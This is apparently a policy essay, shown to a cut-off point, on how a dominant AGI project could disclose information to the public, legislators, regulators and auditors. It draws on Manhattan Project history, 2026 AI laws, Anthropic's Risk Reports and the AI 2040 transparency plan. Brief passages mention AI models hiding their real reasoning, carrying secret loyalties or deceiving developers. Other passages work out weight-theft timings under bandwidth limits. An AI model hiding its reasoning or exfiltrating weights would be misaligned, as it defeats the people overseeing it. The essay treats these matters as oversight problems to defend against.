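In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a small group advising Stimson, had already recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Stimson's office referred the idea of a demonstration to the Interim Committee's scientific panel. The panel's members were Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, all senior figures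 in the project. They replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

Szilard tried to bypass them with a petition to Truman in July, which 70 scientists in Chicago signed. It had to travel through Army channels because its subject was secret. Groves held it until 1 August, and Truman never saw it. Compartmentalization also made it harder to find supporters. John Simpson, a young physicist at the Chicago laboratory, later recalled in an account quoted by CERN Courier that he had not known what Franck and Szilard were doing. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller declined to sign, telling Szilard that the only cause he felt entitled to pursue was lifting the secrecy on the broad issues.

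Secrecy only partly explains why the dissenters failed. The physicist Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to argue for openness about the bomb, and in September they signed a memorandum rejecting his proposal. Truman might well have dismissed the petition too, but he made his decision without knowing that dozens of scientists who had worked on the weapon objected to using it this way.

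### The Smyth Report

Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army published an account of how it had made the bomb, now known as the Smyth Report. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had been preparing it since 1944. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, identifies two motives for publishing it. Bush and his colleague James Conant wanted citizens to have the basic facts they would need to decide what to do about atomic energy. Groves wanted a clear limit on what the some 500,000 people who had worked on the project could discuss, because he feared that without one they would leak its secrets piecemeal. They could discuss anything in the report and were to assume that everything else was still secret.

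Smyth first wrote a fuller draft, then cut it to fit release rules that he, Groves and the physicist Richard Tolman had drawn up. An item could appear if it was already known, was fairly obvious, or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Tolman then checked every paragraph. Smyth left out nearly all the numerical constants, as he told Oppenheimer in a letter discussed in Restricted Data's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), and he withheld the nature of the barriers used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge.

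The British disliked the plan and accepted it only under pressure. Stimson called a carefully prepared statement the "lesser evil" in a diary entry quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008). Truman made the final decision.

The rules also distorted the report's account of the project. Basic physics was easier to release than chemistry or engineering, and Smyth was a physicist, so the report gave little space to the chemists, metallurgists and engineers who had made the bomb possible. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose work Wellerstein discusses, traces this bias through later histories of the project. An official public account can therefore mislead readers about a project as a whole even if every sentence in it is true.

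Whether the report helped the Soviet Union is still disputed. Pry states that it aided the Soviet effort to separate isotopes. Critics at the time thought Groves had protected the wrong information, because anyone who knew in general which methods had worked would discover the details by pursuing them. Soviet experts certainly read the report closely. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The Americans deleted that sentence from the next edition, so anyone comparing the two could see what the censors regretted publishing. Restricted Data recounts that the sentence appeared word for word in the Russian translation.

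In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth defended his work. He argued that Hiroshima had disclosed the most important fact, that a bomb could work, and that other countries already knew the basic principles. He added that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb quickly even though the United States had released no official information on it. Smyth was not neutral, and he listed the cause of the Hanford reactor poisoning among the secrets he had kept without mentioning that the first edition revealed the problem. Still, spies had already given the Soviet Union far more precise information than the report contained. According to the intelligence historian Houghton, the Soviet atomic test in 1949 came almost four years before American experts had thought it possible. No one has shown how much of that time, if any, the Smyth Report saved the Soviets.

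### The 1946 Act and the end of the partnership

Smyth also argued that Congress could not have seriously debated civilian control of atomic energy without the published facts. That debate produced the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the programme from the Army to a civilian commission. But the legislators who wrote the Act did not know about the still-secret Quebec Agreement. They barred sharing restricted data with other countries and made no exception for Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

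Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes the attempts to repair the relationship between Britain and the United States. The two governments agreed to a limited exchange of technical information in 1948, but it broke down, and new negotiations failed in 1950 after Fuchs was exposed as a spy. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Its right to information had rested on a private promise between Roosevelt and Churchill, and by the time Congress voted to restrict sharing in 1946, Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office. The members of a joint AGI project would be safer if each country's legislature had publicly approved their rights to information.

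### How far the comparison with AGI holds

In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told Truman in April 1945 that scientists in many countries knew parts of the process, but that no other nation could match the American position for some years. A rival needed uranium and enormous plants, so Groves could safely publish principles as long as he protected the engineering. His release rules would protect an AGI project less well, because the principle behind a training method may be the valuable secret, and because a thief could copy the model weights, which had no equivalent in the bomb project.

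If AI systems did much of the research, the project could give each copy of a model access to only one compartment and log everything it read, which Groves could never do with a physicist. But a new model trained on records from every compartment would combine knowledge that no employee was allowed to combine, and anyone able to question it freely could get around the restrictions.

Outsiders would also get fewer warnings from a smaller human workforce. Engel heard rumours because 120,000 people worked at sites across the country. Franck and Szilard understood the bomb well enough to object because the project could not have built it without scientists like them. A project that relied on AI for most of its research could employ far fewer people who knew what it was doing, and it would lose less if they resigned in protest.

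Groves could also count on wartime patriotism, and Pry doubts that American politicians today would trust one another enough to repeat the arrangement. Funding may be the larger difference, since Stimson briefed the seven legislators when the Army could no longer pay for the bomb without asking Congress. A national AGI project would probably also need to ask Congress for money, but a company with enough revenue and private investment would not, so Congress would have to require it by law to share information.

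## Tiered disclosure: who is told what, and when

A project can protect its secrets while telling some outsiders more than others. A regulator might read every test result within a week, and the public might get a summary every three months. Each is a disclosure tier, which is a defined audience together with the facts it receives, their level of detail and the delay before it receives them. The Smyth Report was a single publication, but an AGI project changes from month to month, so unless it publishes nearly everything, it needs a timetable and rules for what happens between reports.

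### What a working scheme needs

The rules have to list the facts that the project must report, because otherwise its managers decide what is worth mentioning. For each fact, the rules specify who is told, in how much detail, and how soon. They also list events that trigger an early report, because a model could become dangerous long before the next quarterly report is due. Someone outside the project has to read the reports given to all the audiences and check that they agree.

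Anthropic already has a voluntary system of tiered disclosure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that can choose directors) and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. The company must note each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for it.

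Anthropic's reports may describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the newest public assessment could be about seven months old when the next one appears. To shorten this gap, Anthropic promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed in public. The 30 days start only once the company has determined this, so a slow assessment also delays the extra analysis.

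Stix and colleagues recommend that a developer describe a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards to cleared staff and relevant government agencies before anyone uses the model internally.

### An example for a dominant project

A disclosure scheme for a dominant project could cover the five kinds of information that outsiders need. In this example, the members' representatives vote on major steps, the regulator has its own engineers, and the cleared committee is eight people allowed to see the most dangerous material.

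| Fact | Public | Members' representatives | Regulator | Cleared committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of the best internal model | Summary by field, every 3 months | Test scores, monthly | All results and methods, within 7 days | Dangerous outputs, in a secure room |
| Plans | Purpose of each large training run, 3 months after it starts | Purpose, cost and main risks, 30 days before it starts | The same, plus the testing plan | Secret military or intelligence uses, 30 days before they start |
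| Use of computing power | Internal share to the nearest 10%, yearly | Share by purpose, every 3 months | Use by each team, monthly | Raw logs, on request |
| Safety evidence | Conclusions and known gaps, every 3 months | Safety case without attack details, before each vote | Full safety case and test records, before each vote | Unrepaired security flaws, within 24 hours |
| Whom the AI serves | Complete model spec, on adoption | Every exception and who approved it, within 7 days | Training records and tests for secret loyalties, monthly | Exceptions for secret uses, before they start |
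| After a trigger event | Notice within 30 days | Notice within 72 hours | Alert within 24 hours | Alert within 24 hours |

Access depends on the kind of information as well as the tier. The public reads the whole model spec, because hiding it would do little for security. Even the regulator doesn't need working cyberattacks for most of its work.

Publishing less detail can hide a change even when every published figure is correct. If the share of computing power used internally rose from 36% one year to 44% the next, the public figure, rounded to the nearest 10%, would be 40% in both years. A small checking office, answerable to the members and not to the project, would see both the exact and the rounded figures and could require the project to add that the share had risen.

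### A dangerous capability during training

Suppose the scheme requires the project to report any model that can carry out cyberattacks, defined as breaking into a set of test networks at least 50% of the time. Halfway through a training run, a model scores 55% on a routine test. Some engineers suspect the test was faulty, but the project has to report the result anyway because settling the argument could take weeks.

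Within 24 hours the regulator has the score, the test conditions and the engineers' doubts. The committee's experts read the attack methods in the project's secure area and learn which commercial products are vulnerable. By the third day, the members' representatives know that the model has crossed the threshold, but they do not receive the attack methods. They can call a vote on whether training should continue.

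The companies that make the vulnerable products are in none of the four tiers, yet they need the technical details more urgently than the members do, so the scheme needs a rule for people directly at risk. The committee could authorise the project to tell each company about the flaws in its own product. By day 30, the public learns that an unreleased model crossed the threshold, what the project did about it, and how many flaws are still unrepaired.

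The checking office compares what each group is told. The notice to members says that the project "has paused training", but the regulator's computing records show that it paused only training on hacking tasks. A representative who reads "paused" may see no need for a vote, so the office makes the project correct the notice before the members meet.

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported a comparable event at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company announced that it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity.

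These deadlines give no protection until someone notices the event. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar cites the company's account of an incident in April 2026 that went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A dominant project might have no rival whose disclosure would lead to such a review, so its scheme should require regular reviews of old records as well as prompt reports.

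### Rules for AI companies in December 2026

Three US states have passed laws that send some information to the public and some to a state agency. The laws share one basic template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union has a voluntary code that helps companies comply with its AI Act.

| Rule | Status | Public | Confidential | Deadline for serious incidents |
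|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries of internal-use risks and incident reports, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same kinds of document | Similar reports, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
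| Illinois's SB 315 | Most duties start 1 January 2027, audits a year later | The same kinds of document, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of internal-use risks, to the state emergency agency; incident reports, to the agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; the Commission has had powers to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full safety framework and model reports, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

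Under SB 53, large developers send California a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They may redact trade secrets and security details from public documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. The public cannot obtain the confidential reports through a records request.

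Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to a summary of the law by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the audit summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

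The EU Code asks developers to give the AI Office a full report on a model by the time they put it on the market, though in some cases they get up to 15 more working days. It also asks them to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Independent evaluators must normally take part in the testing.

None of these rules would handle the hacking example well. California defines a critical safety incident as a death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases that risk. A high test score does not qualify. The state might learn of the score in the next summary of internal-use risks, up to three months later, and the public might have to wait until release. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that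 a model will exceed a set amount of training computation. The AI Office would probably know the model existed, but it might never receive the full report if the project used the model only internally.

These laws also largely omit the information that would show how quickly a project was pulling ahead. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, found that the early mandates did not focus on indicators of automated AI research, which outsiders knew mainly from voluntary and patchy releases. A dominant project might also fall outside the laws' main duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and California uses the same threshold for its heavier duties. A government programme, or a company that stopped selling its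 models, could fall below that threshold. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) avoids part of this problem by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

### How Congress oversees secret programmes

If the project belonged to the US government, Congress could apply methods it already uses to oversee secret programmes. The Pentagon runs some of its most sensitive work as special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification does. Each year, the Secretary of Defense reports to the defence committees of both houses on the programmes' budgets and progress. The Pentagon must also notify the committees at least 30 days before it starts a new programme. For an AGI project, advance notice would be more useful than a detailed account afterwards, because members could still object.

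The Secretary can leave information out of the yearly report if including it would harm national security. Only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee then receive the omitted information. A similar exception applies to covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. The president normally informs both intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only the "Gang of Eight". These are the party leaders in the House and Senate and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. Since 2010, the president has had to give written reasons for the restriction and reconsider it within 180 days. The other committee members must receive at least a general description.

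These arrangements keep secrets among a few senior politicians from both parties, but those politicians may be unable to judge what they are told. On 17 July 2003, the Bush administration briefed four leaders of the intelligence committees on an NSA programme that intercepted communications without warrants. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices.

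The programme continued, and the public learned of it only when *The New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. Rockefeller then released the letter, which proved that he had objected but achieved little else. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that a senator had considerable power over the executive branch and need not have been helpless. Rockefeller could perhaps have pressed for a closed hearing or tried to block funds, but he would have had to act on a briefing he did not feel able to assess.

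A cleared committee for an AGI project would face harder technical questions than Rockefeller did. It would need its own engineers and lawyers with the same clearance, the right to keep documents, and a way to bring unresolved objections to the full Congress. Otherwise the project could claim to have informed Congress when nobody there could check what they were told.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

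Even expert readers can form the wrong impression if the version for their tier omits how uncertain an estimate is. In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could read. The company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

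METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

The factor matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as one sign of "dramatic acceleration". The doubling counts only if the company observes or expects it and finds it plausible that automated research is a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year brings two years' progress, which is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

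Progress at *r* times the normal rate would give a yearly gain of 9^*r*. The gain is 27-fold at 1.5 times the normal rate and about 76-fold, close to the threshold, at 1.97 times. A government would prepare very differently for these two cases, but "less than two" describes both. This comparison assumes that METR's indicator tracks overall progress, which a single indicator may not do.

The two versions did not contradict each other. Anthropic's best estimate was below two, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company publicly acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI. The public version also disclosed more than the law required in some respects. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it revealed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared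 more powerful than the company's best released one. But someone who read only the public version could conclude that the company had not yet reached the threshold, while a director who read the private one had reason to ask whether the company had already crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

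Anthropic then gave investors a third account, warning in a securities filing from early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Some of the difference from August probably reflects three more months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, judged from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

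### What cross-checking would fix

The checking office in the example could have compared the two Risk Reports before publication and asked whether the private one would change an important conclusion drawn from the public one. It could also apply a stricter rule to estimates, under which a public range may be wider than the private range but must contain all of it. If the private range were 1.6 to 2.2, the project could publish "between 1.5 and 2.5" but not "below 2". Anthropic would have given up little secrecy by following this rule, because the public already knew the company estimated the figure at below two. Adding that it was close to two, and might be higher, would not have revealed how the company trains its models.

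Timing matters as much as wording. News outlets reported on the public version on 14 August, and METR's review followed twelve weeks later, on 5 November. Similarly, METR (2026) did not examine the same section of Anthropic's February report until May. It found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, but thought the report's own evidence was inadequate to show this. An outside check could have caught both problems before the report was published and the public relied on it.

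The project should not decide for itself when it needs an outside review. Anthropic's policy requires a full one when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic itself judges whether the model has crossed it. When the estimate is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, that judgement can determine whether the review is compulsory, although Anthropic did let METR examine the August report.

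An outside checker also needs a way to warn readers when it cannot show them the evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. Under its proposal, serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if that failed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could tell readers this.

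Cross-checking can't correct a mistake that appears in every version. If the project's own measurement is wrong, the reports to all four tiers may agree and all be wrong, so the checker also needs access to the records behind them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls for Congress to obtain METR's unredacted report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Members who received the report would need staff who could interpret measurements of model training, or they would be in much the same position as Rockefeller in 2003.

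## Publishing nearly all of the research

Under tiered disclosure, a project reports only the facts that the rules require. It could instead publish everything except what the rules allow it to hide. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts, designed such a system for AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario they published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the other was doing. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast.

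### Four regimes

Kokotajlo's team compared four ways to handle information about AI research. All four are meant to keep hostile states from getting model weights while letting the two governments verify how each uses its computing power.

| Regime | Who sees the research | What leaves the research site | Share of algorithms that leak (team's guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Nearly everything except weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items | About 67% |
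| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on the site | Partly redacted reports, weights on their way to customer data centres, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave | Only weights on their way to customer data centres | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody, because the research stops | Declarations of computing power, which inspectors check | No estimate |

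Under filtered transparency, both governments would approve each report before it left the site. Algorithmic security is stricter because a report could hide an encoded piece of the weights, and researchers who go home can tell their governments what they know. The auditors would be sealed in too, so people outside would have to trust their judgement with almost no way to check it.

The ban resembles a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. A ban leaves much less to be transparent about, but a dominant project could not continue under it, so the other three regimes matter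 more here.

### How total research transparency would work

The plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers. Anyone may send a request, but only verified model outputs may leave. Research data centres train new models and run experiments. Technology companies would still own them, and several companies would share each campus. American and Chinese auditors would make sure every company logged its work, with the help of monitoring devices.

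The logs would go into two internal stores. An opaque store would hold the weights, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs, and some of the training data and settings. No human, including the developers, could look inside it. A transparent store would hold everything else, including code, the prompts given to AI systems, and their chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). People on the site could read the transparent store directly, while everyone else would have to request material from it.

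Suppose a university researcher suspects that a company is training its model to favour one politician. The researcher could ask an AI inside the site to search the transparent store and write a report, then bid in a continuous auction for the bandwidth to send it out. Once the report left, a copy would go into a free public database, where the company's critics and defenders could examine it. A public record would list everything that entered or left the site, including requests like this one.

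Outsiders could also buy computing power on the site and run their own experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the companies' researchers. AI systems that do AI research would run only inside these sites, under strict controls.

### What 1 megabyte a second lets through

A shared limit of about 1 megabyte per second applies to all information sent to the public database. It is meant to protect the weights, like the limit proposed for SL5 enclaves.

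At 1 megabyte per second, sending a 2-terabyte weight file would take about 23 days, even if the thief had the whole channel. A thief who could use only 1% of the channel without anyone noticing would need more than six years. A 200-kilobyte description of an algorithm would take a fifth of a second over the whole channel. As the plan intends, the limit greatly slows the theft of a model but does almost nothing to stop the spread of ideas.

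Two terabytes is a realistic size. The model card for *Kimi K3*, the Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They would fill 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each and 2.8 at one byte each, so copying them would take 16 to 32 days.

Twenty-three days is still a short time for such a valuable file. A limit of 1 megabyte a second allows about 86 gigabytes a day, compared with one gigabyte in the earlier example of a sealed enclave, because so many outsiders would need to read material over the connection. Compression could help because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes, text is generally easier to compress than weights. If the site compressed its reports to a tenth of their size, it could cut the limit to 100 kilobytes a second without delaying anyone, and the theft would take 231 days. But a thief might settle for a cruder copy of the model.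 A version a quarter of the size would take about six days to steal at the original limit.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* applied the idea to data centres serving customers. Its author, who was not a security expert, gave the limits about a 25% chance of cheaply stopping all theft that did not involve breaking into the building, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. The design also called for a building with a single entrance and searches of everyone leaving. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that Anthropic already uses outgoing bandwidth limits to protect its weights.

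The 1-megabyte limit can't apply to every connection, because new weights have to travel from the research site to the inference data centres, and at that speed each delivery would take weeks. The plan gives the weights a much faster route, which a capable thief would probably attack first.

### How much would leak

The leak estimates are guesses, which Kokotajlo's team calls very rough. The team says its members are not security experts and invites experts to make better estimates. Even for total transparency, the estimate is well below 100%, partly because some progress comes from large datasets that would stay on the site.

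If the guesses are about right, filtering achieves surprisingly little. It would still let out about 70% as many algorithms as full publication (47 divided by 67), and the public would lose most of its ability to check the research. But the estimates don't cover how quickly the ideas would leak. Full publication would release them almost at once, while under filtering they might take months or years to spread from one researcher to another. Some training methods stay valuable only for weeks, so a delay could protect the project's lead more than you would expect from the percentages.

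The 14% figure depends on isolating people more completely than security specialists think practical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who did consult such specialists, consider complete isolation of algorithmic ideas "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible". Even their strictest security level restricts researchers' travel but does not confine them to the site indefinitely. Many leading researchers would probably refuse to work under algorithmic security.

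Kokotajlo's team accepts that ideas will leak and tries to reduce the number of new ones. Under its plan, regulators would slow the discovery of better algorithms and let most progress come from larger training runs, which are easier to see and limit.

### The case for publishing

Kokotajlo's team recommends total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Officials have to decide whether a developer's safety case is convincing, and the only experts with current information usually work for the developer. Officials could share the evidence privately with academics and rival companies, but they would have to choose the right experts, and the rivals might share the developer's dislike of regulation. If the evidence is public, anyone can find a mistake and publish it, and a court can judge whether a regulator treated a company fairly.

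More people could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Most researchers with the relevant skills have no access to the latest models or evidence. The essay *How useful is the information you get* pointed out in May 2026 that two months of inside information could be far more useful once AI research speeds up, so outside researchers' disadvantage may grow.

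The plan's example of how publication weakens racing incentives is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. Each company may study it for fear that a competitor will do so first, even though readable reasoning is safer. If every company could see the others' research, they would know that nobody was trying it, and a company that did try would have to share any advantage immediately. This is one specific temptation that publication would remove, but the example doesn't show that disclosure calms competitors in general.

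The fourth benefit is protection against hidden loyalties. If the log covers every step of training, a company that secretly teaches its model to serve its chief executive leaves evidence that outsiders can find. Government auditors might miss this evidence because they are busy, or ignore it because they share the company's politics. A developer could also learn what a small team of auditors usually checks, but it could not predict everything the public might look for in the logs.

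### Costs and objections

Kokotajlo's team concedes that total transparency could encourage safety theatre. A company might avoid testing for dangerous behaviour if it could not keep an embarrassing result private. Filtered transparency would reduce this problem, because only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the result.

Publication would also help covert projects. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones, because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. His argument applies to large training runs, but not to techniques that need little computing power to improve models anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.

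Leading companies would probably oppose the plan because it would give away the methods that put them ahead, and governments would dislike informing their rivals. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's team put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites individual estimates of 3–15%, and the team's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

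The plan tries to make its effects reversible. If the agreement collapses, the parties are to destroy any data centres built since it was made, but they could not take back ten years of algorithms published under the transparency rules.

Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but complains that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents settle it by bargaining and threats. A member of Kokotajlo's team replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

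The critic also fears surveillance, because the plan would let governments monitor most of the computing power that runs AI for customers. Kokotajlo treats customers' privacy as separate from research transparency, and a project could publish its research without exposing anyone's conversations. But the monitoring equipment would still exist, and a later government could use it more widely.

### How far this carries over to a single project

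Some of the plan's protections depend on two governments distrusting each other. Chinese monitors would have a strong incentive to expose an American company that left something out of its logs, and American monitors would have the same incentive to expose a Chinese company. In a national project, one government would control both the research and the logs, so the public could search the transparent store but could not be sure it was complete. A joint project could do better if its members placed their own monitors on site. It would also have a voting rule, such as the one in the Intelsat-style proposal, for deciding what to do when someone found a problem.

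The effect on competitors would also be different. Kokotajlo's team wants other companies and countries to catch up because it regards a monopoly on advanced AI as dangerous, but the leaders of a dominant project would see this as losing their lead. How much they lost would depend on where the lead came from. A project with ten times as much computing power as anyone else could publish its algorithms and stay ahead for some time, but one with better methods and ordinary hardware could not. Without an agreement to limit computing power, rivals could also apply what they learned to training runs of any size.

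Outside scrutiny would be more valuable for a dominant project, although fewer outsiders might understand what they read. Calming a race would bring less benefit if no serious race remained.

An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), is a better fit. It considers a project whose leaders hide their progress while a few dozen people judge whether its AI is safe. It recommends that a company publish its safety case and its internal models' best scores, let staff criticise the safety case without prior approval, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. The company could keep its weights secret, and the proposal does not ask it to publish its algorithms.

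Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay, previously opposed openness because he feared it would intensify competition. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race almost as hard anyway and that China would learn of the project's progress through spying. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from most of Congress, which supports his point about spying. But giving 10,000 researchers access to a model would create a new way to copy its abilities from its answers. US agencies accuse Chinese companies of using this method, and the project would need to monitor the researchers' accounts closely.

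A single project without an international agreement has a much stronger case for publishing its safety evidence and training objectives than for publishing every algorithm. Outsiders need the evidence and objectives to judge whether the AI is safe and whom it serves. They can often judge this without being told how to build a competing AI, although some safety claims will depend on details of the training method.

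### Auditing as a substitute

An evaluator at METR would prefer total transparency but expects to settle for less. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the evaluator writes that total transparency would require forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Third-party auditing requires less disclosure, because a few trusted outsiders see the confidential evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

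METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, shows what an audit can miss. The evaluators had to decide in advance what argument they wanted to make about risk, then write questions clearly connected to it. They asked whether any model reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said no, but they could not ask a company for a detailed description of its training process, which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. One evaluator repeats a friend's comparison with a security audit in which the auditor never sees the blueprints and has to ask the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

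Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. Once the group could consult more colleagues, those colleagues raised many considerations it had missed. In a separate exercise inside a company, a single METR employee went three weeks without being able to tell a manager how the work was going.

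Auditing also works less well when a rule is vague. Many AI companies say they intend not to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, because a model trained this way might learn to hide its real reasoning. Several have admitted doing some of this training by accident. If the training records were public, researchers at other companies could examine each case and argue about whether it broke the spirit of the promise. An auditor who relies on a questionnaire learns about a case only if the company has noticed it and one of the questions covers it.

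Better terms for auditors could recover part of what auditing loses. A dominant project could let its auditors ask open-ended questions, search training records themselves and discuss what they find with a larger group of cleared experts. Evaluators working inside the companies already have some of this freedom. Each additional expert increases the risk of a leak, but letting a few dozen people read confidential records would expose far less than a public database would, and the project could stop sharing new information if the arrangement failed.

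## Whether disclosure speeds rivals up or reassures them

Anything a dominant project tells the public also reaches its competitors. They might respond by working faster and cutting safety tests, or they might decide that they can't win the race or that losing it would be tolerable.

A disclosure can teach a rival a method, prove that something is possible, change the rival's estimate of how far behind it is, or change its view of what the leader intends to do with the technology.

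One announcement can have all four effects, and some may speed rivals up while others discourage or reassure them. Suppose a project announces that its best model can do AI research without human help and publishes the safety case. Rivals learn that automated research works, so investing in it looks less risky. They may also learn that they are two years behind rather than six months, which could discourage them. A detailed account of the tests may hint at how the project trained the model. And if the safety case shows that the model will not help anyone seize power, foreign governments have less to fear from coming second.

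### A simple contest

Economists often model a race as a contest in which more effort raises a side's chance of winning. Suppose a leader and a follower compete for a prize worth *V*, and each unit of the leader's effort counts as much as *a* units of the follower's. If the leader spends *x* and the follower spends *y*, the leader wins with probability *ax*/(*ax* + *y*).

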